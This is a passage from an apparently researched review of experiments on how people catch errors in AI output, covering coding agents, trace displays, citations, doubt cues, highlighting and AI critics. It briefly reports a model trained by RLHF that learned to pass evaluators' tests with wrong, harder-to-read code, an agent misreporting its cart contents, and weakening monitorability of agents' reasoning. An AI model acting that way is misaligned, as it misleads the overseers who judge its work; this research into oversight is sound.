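Only six of the 43 failures came from people who relied on the compulsory check alone, so telling participants to check more would not have addressed the main problem. In 23 others, participants made extra checks, but only generic ones. In five, they tested a plausible risk that wasn't the defect, and in another five, they misread evidence that was on the screen. In the last four, they recognized the defect but failed to repair it.

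Once participants had evidence that revealed the defect, they resolved it in 26 of 35 cases. This doesn't prove that a targeted check would help everyone as much. The researchers didn't assign people to different kinds of check, so those who thought of a good test may also have been better at reading and repairing code. The researchers also had to use judgment to identify the stages. When a second researcher independently coded about a quarter of the messages and test inputs, the two coders agreed 75 percent of the time.

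In interviews after the experiment, some participants described generic checking. One ran the tests and the compulsory check and said, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Another copied the instructions into a message and asked the agent to handle edge cases, and a third had the agent write the tests. Letting an agent write tests can work, but the user still has to know which requirements the tests leave out. The participant who noticed that the supplied example never mixed upper and lower case wrote a test for that requirement, and the test failed.

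### Confidence, time and skill

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met every requirement. When they had left a silent defect in the code, they chose 4 or 5 in 79 percent of cases. Those who had resolved the defect were barely more confident, averaging 4.30 compared with 4.12 in the first round and 4.22 compared with 3.94 in the second. Learning that some of their earlier solutions had failed did not noticeably improve people's sense of which later ones were right. Confidence was highest on the billing task, which most people got right, but it was also above 4 on the back-to-back classes task, which almost everyone got wrong.

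So feeling sure of a result is little reason to skip checking it. People were somewhat better at judging how carefully they had checked. The sixteen participants who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded. The ratings were less informative when Dissanayake and colleagues compared one person with another, probably because people use such scales differently.

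Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognized the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, partly because anyone who found a defect then had to repair it and test again. They spent 62 percent of their time not typing on tasks where they resolved the defect, compared with 43 percent where they didn't, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Neither eye movements nor heart rate reliably showed whether someone was about to miss a defect.

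More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects. The six beginners resolved 17 percent, the 23 intermediate programmers 39 percent and the seven advanced programmers 57 percent. The less skilled programmers were not correspondingly less confident, so a beginner can end up trusting an agent's code without being able to judge it. People who often delegated long tasks to AI were not detectably more thorough or more successful than those who rarely did. With only 36 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but it showed no sign that people learn to catch silent errors simply by using agents a lot.

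### Learning between rounds

Participants resolved 27.8 percent of silent defects in the first round and 51.4 percent in the second. They made extra checks about as often in both rounds, in about 92 percent and 91 percent of tasks, but learned more from them in the second. They recognized the defect in 54 percent of second-round tasks, up from 31 percent. They also produced revealing evidence in 57 percent of tasks, up from 42 percent, though that increase could be due to chance.

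The results shown between rounds may have caused the improvement. One participant, who had expected to pass all three tasks, concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly from then on. Practice may also have helped, because participants had become used to the interface and had a better idea of how the code might go wrong. Each person also met correct code, a silent defect and a visible failure in the same order in both rounds, so an observant participant could have guessed which task to distrust. The improvement is unlikely to have come from an easier second set of tasks, because the researchers varied which set came first. To separate the other causes, they would have needed a group that did both rounds without seeing any results.

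People may also become more alert briefly after a visible failure. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues accounted for task difficulty, but those 11 tasks came from six people, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

If alertness simply wore off, people should return to their usual rate of resolving silent defects. Participants who met the silent defect before the visible failure in a round resolved about 39 percent, far more than one in 11. Chance, or differences between the small groups, probably exaggerated the contrast. Across all tasks, participants did about equally well whether the silent defect came before or after the visible failure.

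### Judging a single line of code

In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants could fail because they didn't think of a useful test, couldn't interpret the output or couldn't write the repair. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested only whether programmers could judge if an LLM-written assertion was right. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result and raises an error if it isn't. Some researchers have proposed that programmers review short assertions instead of reading everything an AI writes, which only helps if they can tell a right assertion from a wrong one.

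In the experiment, 86 Python programmers each received ten functions, every one with an assertion written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, both now long superseded. Participants accepted 73.9 percent of the correct assertions and flagged only 49.0 percent of the incorrect ones. The hit rate of 0.49 and false-alarm rate of 0.26 give a *d′* of about 0.6, which is only slightly better than guessing.

One function returned the numbers that two lists have in common, without repeats. A faulty assertion for it was wrong when the first list repeated a number. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function should return a single 1, but the assertion required two. The two examples in the function's description didn't expose the error, because neither repeated a number in its first list. Only 10 percent of the programmers who saw this assertion recognized that it was wrong, while 92 percent of those who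 saw the correct version accepted it. To spot the error, programmers needed an example that nobody had given them, as with the ignored refund.

Kaufman and colleagues also asked ten other programmers to think aloud while they judged five assertions each. When they decided an assertion was wrong, they usually worked through an example that would break it (18 of 29 cases). In 14 of those cases, they already suspected a problem and used the example to confirm it. This could explain why people miss plausible errors, since they save their best test for results that already look suspicious. Gut feeling played a part in 12 judgments, and seven of those were wrong.

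As in the larger programming tasks, programmers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. It averaged about 4 out of 5 whether the assertion was right or wrong and whether or not they judged it correctly. Adding a plain-language explanation of the assertion didn't improve accuracy overall, and explanations that left out one of the assertion's conditions made people more confident than no explanation.

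Response time was more informative. Participants took an average of 123 seconds when they identified an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one by mistake. They didn't have to repair anything, so repair work can't explain the difference, as it might in Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks. This doesn't show that making people wait would help, since someone who has spotted a problem has a reason to keep looking.

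The two experiments had different results on expertise, and neither result is strong enough to settle whether it helps. Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that programming experience, knowledge of Python or use of language models predicted accuracy. But most of their participants rated their Python as moderate or better, so there were few beginners to compare. Skill may also matter more when people have to devise tests and fix code than when they judge one line.

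### Factual answers and written drafts

People miss errors in ordinary factual answers too, even when they can check those answers elsewhere. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions along with a chatbot's answers, three of which were wrong. Participants could consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. One question was which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, but the chatbot's answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito. That answer is misdirected because mosquitoes kill many people as a group, and the question was about one individual animal.

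Participants still relied too much on the chatbot even though checking an answer took only a web search. Some looked up every answer and others looked up none. Whether they checked depended more on their existing opinions of chatbots than on the answer itself, so their checking was not targeted. Some of those who checked everything wrongly assumed that the questions were too hard for the chatbot. Participants who knew more about chatbots answered more accurately when the chatbot was wrong. In the programming experiment, by contrast, people who used agents often did no better, although frequent use is not the same as knowing how chatbots fail.

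Yazan and colleagues also varied the chatbot's conversational style. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with it more often if its style was warm than if it was neutral. A friendly tone is not evidence that an answer is correct, so this is another case of people responding to how an answer sounds. But the stakes were low, since participants earned only ten pence for each question they answered.

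*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compares right and wrong suggestions more directly. Participants who saw a model's two candidate answers adopted its suggestion 77 percent of the time when it was right and 61 percent of the time when it was wrong. They had some ability to tell the two apart but still accepted most wrong suggestions. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion gave the right answer only 28.9 percent of the time, so on hard questions, users who notice a problem often have no better answer.

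A writing experiment suggests that the questions people ask themselves affect whether they catch errors. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), an AI produced a plan and a draft for each of five projects, with errors in three of the projects. Different groups of participants received different prompts to reflect. Those given "what if" prompts accepted faulty drafts most often, and those given prompts about assumptions did so least often. The difference was modest, but it fits the results on targeted checks, since a prompt about assumptions directs attention to something that can be wrong.

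### Fatigue from checking

Checking an AI's work can tire people even when the AI makes the rest of the job easier. In *When Help Hurts*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 60 people complete three Python tasks and compared three ways of using the same language model with working unaided. Those who had the model finished faster, wrote more accurate code and reported a lower workload. The researchers also built an index of "verification load" from signs such as failed runs, rewritten code, pauses and switches between activities. This load partly explained why participants' stress and fatigue rose from one task to the next.

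*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that people's workload went up when they used AI to help them understand existing code, regardless of the size of the code or their experience. The proposed reason is that they still have to understand the code and must also compare the AI's explanation with their own understanding. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the more favorable findings of Fan and colleagues, because an assistant that writes code takes over part of the job, while one that explains code may leave the reader with the whole job and an explanation to check.

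The detection experiments haven't shown that tired people miss more silent errors. In Dissanayake and colleagues' sessions, physical signs of arousal declined over time, yet people caught more defects in the second round. Learning could have hidden an effect of fatigue. Experimenters also tend to end sessions before people get tired. Kaufman and colleagues limited everyone to ten assertions because people in a pilot study began to lose attention after that. A proper test would plant comparable errors early and late in a full day's work.

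### Planted errors and daily use

When researchers plant an error, they know about it even if the participant never notices it. Users' own reports leave out the errors they missed. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) found that students mostly described invented citations and false facts, and suggests that this reflects which errors are easy to verify, not which are most common. Flawed reasoning takes more knowledge to spot, so students would be less likely to report it. An experiment can count these errors too and compare how people handle them under different conditions.

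These catch rates don't carry over to daily use, though. The agent's first version was faulty in four of every six programming tasks, and half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Errors this frequent give people good reason to stay suspicious. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before the experiment. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another said that when busy, they might not notice they had stopped checking. If people are more likely to miss rare errors, as Bainbridge's account of monitoring would suggest, the experiments overestimate how many errors they would catch from a reliable agent.

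Low stakes may push the result the other way. One participant told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks had not seemed serious enough to deserve much effort, and several of the earlier interviewees said they checked important work more closely. A programmer who has to maintain the code may check it more carefully than a laboratory volunteer and will know the project better, but may also have far more to read than one short function.

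The experiments also define a correct answer unusually clearly. Participants in the programming study had a written list of every requirement and could check the code against it. Experiments with such complete instructions therefore show little about how people notice when an underspecified request leads to an answer they didn't want.

Experiments with planted errors also end when the participant hands off the work. Outside the laboratory, a gym member who never gets their refund would probably complain, and the silent error would come to light weeks later. These experiments can measure how many errors participants miss, but not how many someone else would find later or how much harm the errors would do in the meantime.

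## What the agent shows: experiments on traces, summaries, sources and doubt

People could have found many of the errors they missed in those experiments by looking at the right line or trying the right input. An agent's interface strongly influences where the user looks. It can show every step or only a summary, include sources or leave them out, and present results as uncertain or certain. A better display should help people reject more wrong results without rejecting more right ones. Several displays that people liked, or that made them faster, did not clearly do this.

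### Reading the full trace

Magentic-UI, the interface in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, showed nearly everything. It listed the agent's plan, described each action, summarized groups of actions and saved screenshots at regular intervals. The twelve participants worked for a large technology company and were familiar with agents, but hadn't used this one. They ran three tasks at once, a setup meant to encourage them to leave the agent working and come back later.

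Ten of the twelve completed aquarium attempts ended with the wrong total. The most common reason was the estimated youth price, and none of the three people who noticed it found the right answer. Five of the ten attempts to list a recipe site's tuna appetizers were wrong, usually because the agent hadn't scrolled down to the appetizer section. One of the nine attempts to order a pizza went wrong.

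These failure rates reflect both an early agent and its users, so they are weak evidence of how often a current agent would fail. The way people reviewed the work is more likely to apply to current agents. Many focused on the final result, and some opened the trace only if something in the result looked unlikely. They would miss an error such as a total based on a guessed ticket price, because the total looks plausible. Most participants also found the trace long and repetitive, which made it hard to return to after doing something else.

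### Three shorter versions

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, imagined returning to a finished task and judged whether the agent's answer was right. The full trace was always available beside the summary.

- The *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The *cited text* described the answer and how the agent had reached it, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
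- The *specification* listed the requirements that the answer had to meet and the assumptions that the agent had made.

The answers came from runs with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and much stronger models have come out since. For each kind of summary, the answer was wrong in two tasks and right in one.

| Summary | Wrong answers detected | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 390 seconds |
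| Cited text | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 525 seconds |

The specification did best, but on wrong answers it led the flowchart by only six judgments. Each summary also had its own tasks, so the flowchart's may have been harder. People spent about a third longer with the specification and turned to the full trace more often, eight times compared with four for the flowchart and two for the cited text. Some of the specification's advantage may have come from that extra reading.

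On average, participants liked the specification best and the full trace least. But when the researchers asked eight of them which display would best help them check an answer, the full trace came first because it had the most detail.

### Why a reasonable process misleads

When people in the second study accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. Half of the participants gave this reason at least once. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical" and concluded that the answer was right.

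A sensible plan can fail at any step. To work out the aquarium saving, a careful person would look up the pass and ticket prices, multiply the ticket prices by four visits and subtract the pass prices. The agent's plan looks the same whether the agent found the youth price or guessed it, so approving the plan is a generic check that can't expose the guess. A flowchart emphasizes the plan and hides most of the execution, which may be why people did worst with it.

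Looking at the process helps when the agent has skipped a step. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had never read the reviews to check whether the reviewer had a child, as the task required. Participants also struggled when a summary showed too little of the process. Some found it hard to fit the specification's separate items together, and one complained that the cited text changed the order of the steps, which made it harder to see what an early mistake had affected.

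Visible evidence also falsely reassured some participants, who accepted wrong answers because the display showed support for everything they could think to check. When several screenshots supported one claim, people didn't always open all of them.

### How a list of requirements and assumptions works

A system can derive requirements from the request and list them before the agent starts. If someone asks for the price of a train ticket for Friday, one requirement is that the search covers Friday trains. After the run, the display shows whether the agent met each requirement and links to the evidence.

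Assumptions are choices that affect the answer but are hard to predict, because they depend on what the agent finds. On the Seattle Aquarium's website, visitors must tick a box to claim the resident price, and Magentic-UI consistently assumed that the user lived outside Washington State. The Seattle Children's Museum lists all its prices on one page, and there the agent consistently assumed that the user was a resident. The user hadn't said where they lived, so the agent's choice seems to have depended on the website's layout. An ordinary trace shows the page and the price but may not show that the agent had a choice.

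This helps with refinement because it exposes the decision that the agent made for the user. Someone who reads "assumes the family lives outside Washington State" knows both what is wrong and what to write next. A bare total reveals neither. Different entries in the list also call for different responses:

| What the display shows | What probably happened | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| The answer contradicts a requirement | The agent missed part of the request | Restate the requirement and ask the agent to redo that step |
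| A requirement is unconfirmed | The agent couldn't find the information | Suggest a source, or look it up by hand |
| An assumption is wrong | The request was underspecified | Supply the missing fact |
| An assumption is acceptable but matters a lot | Another choice would change the answer | Ask for the result under both choices |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues didn't test these responses, which follow from how the display works. Their participants only judged finished answers and couldn't send the agent a correction, although several wanted to change a requirement or assumption and have the agent act on it. Some evidence suggests that this would help. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study of data analysis in which people could better check and steer an AI's work when it was divided into subgoals and assumptions they could edit.

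The researchers wrote the list's entries by hand and followed the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported in its trace that it had met a requirement, the display marked it as met. In a real product, software would have to write the list, and it could leave out the most important assumption. Two participants in the third study were suspicious when a display listed few or no assumptions.

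### The combined display

The third study combined the specification and the full trace in one interface. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red X if the answer contradicted it. Clicking an entry took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. All the answers came from runs with GPT-5, which newer models have also surpassed.

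Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a slight correction for small samples. For example, people who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 271 seconds with the ordinary trace and 230 with the combined display. Dividing the 41-second difference by the standard deviation of about 62 seconds gives 0.67, which the correction lowers to 0.65. The minus sign in the table means the combined display was faster. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

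| Measure | Ordinary trace | Combined display | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence after catching a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.54 | 4.23 | 0.37 | −0.41 to 1.23 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

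The intervals are very wide. The interval for time runs from a saving of about 95 seconds to a delay of about seven seconds, and the one for accuracy runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain. Only the interval for the increase in confidence among people who accepted a wrong answer excludes zero, and only barely.

Accuracy rose from 73 to 77 percent with the combined display only because participants rejected fewer right answers. Judging from the reported averages, they rejected two right answers with the ordinary trace and none with the combined display, and they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each. The combined display may have reduced underreliance slightly, but overreliance was the same.

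More worryingly, the combined display may have made people's confidence a poorer guide to whether an answer was right. With the ordinary trace, people who accepted a right answer rated their confidence at 5.05 on average, and those who accepted a wrong one at 3.64, so feeling unsure was a useful warning. With the combined display, the averages were 4.71 for right answers and 4.82 for wrong ones. Participants accepted only 11 wrong answers with each display, so chance could explain much of this. If the effect is real, though, the combined display would make a user less likely to feel unsure about the youth price and look it up.

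The researchers think the green check marks may be to blame, since a display that copies the agent's mistakes will sometimes put one beside a requirement the agent missed. Participants also tended to check whatever was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. Every participant felt on at least one task that the agent hadn't searched thoroughly enough, but users can't learn much about the pages it never opened from a list of what it did.

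The comparison may also understate how much the display could help in ordinary use. Participants could browse the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which would help them equally with either display. Several said they wouldn't go to that much trouble in everyday life.

*PageGuide* (2026) found a more encouraging result with a browser extension that marks the agent's evidence on the web page itself. With these marks, the share of correct judgments rose from 65 to 77 percent. Without them, one participant couldn't tell whether the agent was right "because I cannot see the information on the page myself". Marking the original page may work better than a check mark because the user sees the actual price or date in context.

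### Records and reasoning

A trace contains both records of what happened and text that the model wrote about it, and the two can differ. In the one pizza order that went wrong, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The agent logged that it had added three items, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. The participant could have caught the error with a targeted check of the cart, but not by rereading the log.

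People often take a model's explanation as an account of how it reached its answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 16 people to think aloud while they answered questions with ChatGPT. Nine thought its explanations described how it had worked at least somewhat faithfully, especially when the explanations included sources or step-by-step calculations. Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly disagreed. An explanation can give good reasons for an answer even if the model reached it some other way, and users have no reliable way to tell.

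Reading an agent's reasoning may become less useful as models improve. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for the UK's AI Security Institute (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026), reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent from its actions and written reasoning are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

### Explanations and sources

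Kim and colleagues then tested explanations and sources separately in a larger experiment. They gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no style questions each, along with answers from an imaginary chatbot called Theta. The researchers had prepared the answers in 2024 with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity, both running GPT-4o. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could also write a follow-up question they would like to ask.

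| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Had a follow-up question after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67% | 78% | 65% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 28% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 47% |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 26% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was right. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. People often accepted wrong answers throughout because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people get wrong on their own.

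The best display depends on how often the system is right. If the acceptance rates in the table stayed the same, people would make more correct decisions with sources alone when fewer than about 57 percent of the answers were right, and with both sources and an explanation when more were. For a system that is right 90 percent of the time, sources alone would lead to 69 percent correct decisions and both together to 74 percent, although people accept more of the wrong answers when they see both. Kim and colleagues only tested a system that was right half the time, and people might behave differently with a more accurate one.

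Most people who saw a wrong answer without an explanation wanted to ask something else, but only about a quarter did after reading an explanation (last column). A full, fluent answer may therefore make users feel there is nothing to refine, even when it is wrong. Participants couldn't send their questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether asking them would have helped.

Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source, and 45 clicked in all four tasks that had them. When the AI's answer was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for people who had links but didn't click. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the links don't necessarily explain the whole difference. The links were real and mostly accurate, but 63 percent of those who clicked still accepted the wrong answer.

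A source can make an answer seem more credible even if the reader never opens it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ten questions of their own on a website that used ChatGPT with GPT-4. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each group saw zero, one or five citations per answer, and some groups got random citations taken from other people's questions. Citations increased trust, though random ones did so less than relevant ones. Five citations did not increase trust more than one did.

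Participants in that experiment could see a citation's web address by hovering over its number. They did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (just under 10 percent), and those who did tended to trust the answer less. Ding and colleagues interpret checking as a sign of distrust, but seeing an irrelevant address could also have lowered trust. The experiment measured trust and not accuracy, so it can't show whether the citations helped anyone spot a wrong answer.

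Users can sometimes catch an error without leaving the page because the explanation contradicts itself. This was true of three of the twelve explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers. One stated that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at roughly half. People still accepted 70 percent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83 percent of those with consistent ones. The contradictions occurred in only three questions, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference.

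### Expressions of doubt

An agent can also tell its user that it is unsure. In *Keeping Agents Honest*, Asisof, Sou and Nißen (2026) studied cues such as "I'm not sure…" in an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145. They argue that these cues prompt people to verify an answer, and found that they improved user experience. People who verified an answer by reading the agent's explanation reported lower trust and reliance than those who went to the sources, but found the process more seamless.

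This doesn't necessarily contradict Kim and colleagues, whose participants accepted more answers when given an explanation, because reading an explanation to test an answer is different from having one appear beside it. The studies also used different measures, and lower reported reliance doesn't mean that people rejected the right answers. Asisof and colleagues stress that expertise reduces overreliance and makes verification more efficient, which suggests that a cue is less useful to someone who doesn't know how to check.

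Doubt helps only if it leads people to check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which 77 people used a language model to complete quizzes, summaries and travel plans. The researchers had made the model give plausible misinformation. One habit that distinguished the people who relied on it too much was accepting false information even when they hesitated over it. They also tended to copy whole paragraphs and to start without first understanding the task.

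A permanent warning that the system can make mistakes gives users even less to act on, because it appears beside every answer, right or wrong. The same paper cites a 2026 randomized trial in medical education whose title states that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail. A cue about the specific doubtful part, such as "I couldn't find the youth price, so I estimated it", would be more useful because the user could look up one number instead of checking the whole answer.

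*SpanUQ* (2026) describes a method that estimates how uncertain a language model is about each part of its answer, so that an interface can mark the uncertain parts. The method's main weakness is that it misses false claims the model makes with confidence, because consistency-based measures of uncertainty are lowest when the model repeats the same falsehood every time it answers. Users may also assume that unmarked text has been verified when nothing has checked it.

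### Highlighting likely errors

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* (2024) describes a field experiment on this kind of marking at the consulting firm Accenture. *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) reports that 140 of the firm's research professionals took part. They had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles and could use as much of a ChatGPT draft as they liked. One group received plain drafts. A second received drafts with likely errors highlighted in orange and missing information listed in blue below the text. A third received drafts with the orange and blue markings, plus purple highlighting on text that was probably correct.

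The highlighting helped most with omissions. People found 17 percent of them in plain drafts, 54 percent in drafts that marked errors and omissions, and 48 percent in drafts that also marked correct text. This makes sense because missing information leaves nothing on the page to look wrong, so readers have to compare the draft with the original request to notice it. With the blue list, they didn't have to make that comparison themselves, much as with a list of requirements.

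The benefit was less consistent for errors. People with plain drafts missed 31 percent more errors than the other groups in the first task and 10 percent more in the second. People with the purple highlighting took 43 percent longer than people with plain drafts in the first task and 61 percent longer in the second, without any improvement in finding omissions. Marking only errors and omissions had no statistically significant effect on time. An interface therefore seems to work better when it marks only what needs attention.

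These results probably show the most that highlighting can do, because people helped choose what to mark. A fully automatic tool would raise more false alarms and miss more errors. Accenture developed the tool and took part in the study, and Chakraborty is one of its executives.

Participants' final summaries were 60 to 80 percent identical to ChatGPT's drafts, and all three groups gave similar ratings when asked if they had become more aware of the errors to look for. In Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, Gosline, an MIT researcher who worked on the experiment, interprets this as a sign that people overestimate their ability to find errors. Participants may instead have relied on the highlighting and learned little about finding errors themselves, in which case the benefit would disappear without it.

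### Making people think first

Highlighting slows people down at particular points, while *cognitive forcing* makes them think before they can accept an AI's output, for instance by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance significantly more than showing explanations did. They also found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they trusted and liked it. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding thinking, so forcing may do less for the users who are least inclined to check.

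That study predates today's chatbots and involved single recommendations. Its method is hard to apply to an agent because most people delegate a task to avoid working out the answer themselves. A parent who had to calculate the aquarium saving before seeing the agent's total would have little use for the agent. In a lighter version, the parent might write down only what the answer depends on, such as the children's ages and where the family lives, before seeing the total. They could then check the result against that list, but none of these experiments tested this.

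*AI Watchdog* cites five studies with a total of 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. The decision models would predict this, because a trace that takes ten minutes to read doesn't help with a question the user could answer in five.

The form of the prompt also matters. In the 214-person writing experiment in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, the prompts about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not make the work feel more demanding. Yet participants rated the "what if" prompts as more helpful, so a company that chose between the two based on user ratings would have picked the less effective one.

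## Help from a second AI: experiments on critiques, fact checks and debate

Traces and summaries show the user what the agent did. Assisted checking adds a second AI output, such as a list of suspected flaws, to help the user judge the first. Most research on it comes from people studying how to supervise AI systems whose work is too hard to judge unaided, which they call scalable or amplified oversight. Their participants are usually paid raters judging answers they didn't request.

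### Why a second AI could help or mislead

Confirming a flaw can be much easier than finding it. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, give an example from code written by ChatGPT. The code was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", so it checked whether the file's path started with that name. A second model generated a warning that someone could get around the check by giving another folder a similar name. A programmer can confirm this in seconds, because "/safedir2" also starts with "/safedir". The warning supplies the kind of targeted check that many of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants failed to think of.

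But the helper may make the same mistake as the first model and approve a wrong answer. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, compared the errors of people and two AI models, Sonnet and Gemini. The models' errors correlated at 0.60 with each other, but only 0.41 with people's. A second AI also can't supply a fact the user left out. If the request doesn't mention where the family visiting the aquarium lives, the helper has to guess too.

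The helper may also report a flaw that doesn't exist and persuade the user to reject a correct answer. A helper that reports many flaws can therefore increase both the user's hits and false alarms.

### Three results that are easy to confuse

An experiment on assisted checking can show any of these:

- The helper is accurate on its own.
- People judge better with the helper than without it.
- People with the helper judge better than the helper does alone.

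In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 people judge whether difficult claims about facts in Wikipedia were true. People with no help were right 59 percent of the time, while those who read an explanation and verdict from OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo were right 74 percent of the time. But the model's verdicts were right 78 percent of the time, so those readers would have done better by accepting every one.

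Researchers call it human-AI complementarity when a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. Without it, a user who wants only accuracy could save effort by letting the AI decide.

### Critiques

A critique is a short text that points out a flaw in an answer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model on critiques written by people. They then asked people to find flaws in summaries of long passages. Some participants also saw up to eight of the model's critiques, ranked by the model's estimate of how helpful each was. These participants could adopt a critique with one click, edit it, or write their own.

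The researchers had people write some summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Participants found that flaw 45 percent of the time with the critiques and 27 percent without them. The writers judged 71 percent of the criticisms made with the critiques' help to be valid, compared with 73 percent of those made without it. The critiques therefore helped people find more real flaws without making their criticisms noticeably less reliable.

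Participants still missed more than half of the planted flaws. The models could also sometimes identify a poor answer without being able to explain why it was poor. If a critic finds nothing wrong, that is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

McAleese and colleagues, at OpenAI, applied the method to code with a model called CriticGPT, which belonged to the GPT-4 family. They trained and ran it as follows:

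1. Contractors added subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT and described each one.
2. Models wrote several critiques of the altered code, and the contractors ranked them.
3. Another model learned to predict these rankings, and training rewarded CriticGPT for critiques that it scored highly.
4. In use, a search procedure generated 28 candidate critiques and selected one, balancing its score against the number of passages it flagged.

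The code reviewers in the experiment had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per example. They wrote more comprehensive reviews with CriticGPT than alone. These reviews were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, but they contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints because the reviewers often deleted the model's comments. People working alone made the fewest such complaints.

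False alarms also took up time outside the code experiment. OpenAI ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second reviewer agreed only 24 percent of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. That rate is good for an audit of seemingly flawless answers, but someone checking a single result may not want to investigate four complaints to find one that matters. The code in these experiments was also short, whereas current agents can change many files at once.

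### What training on approval does

CriticGPT learned from human rankings through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for outputs that people rate highly. If raters can't tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one, the training rewards both.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested whether this happens in ordinary training, when no one is trying to produce a deceptive model. People were worse at detecting a model's wrong answers after RLHF than before. On programming tasks, the model learned to write partly incorrect programs that passed every test the evaluators had designed. Its programs also became harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for.

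A critic could learn to write convincing but mistaken critiques in the same way. CriticGPT's planted bugs offer some protection, because the contractors who ranked its critiques knew of at least one real flaw that a good critique should mention. They still had to judge whether any other flaws the critiques reported were real.

### Evidence or a verdict?

Fact-checking helpers can show people the evidence, a conclusion, or both. Another group in Si and colleagues' experiment read ten passages from Wikipedia instead of the model's explanation. They were right 73 percent of the time, about as often as the explanation group, but took 2.5 minutes per claim rather than one. The extra reading helped when the model was wrong. People were then right 54 percent of the time with the passages, 49 percent with no help and 35 percent with the explanation.

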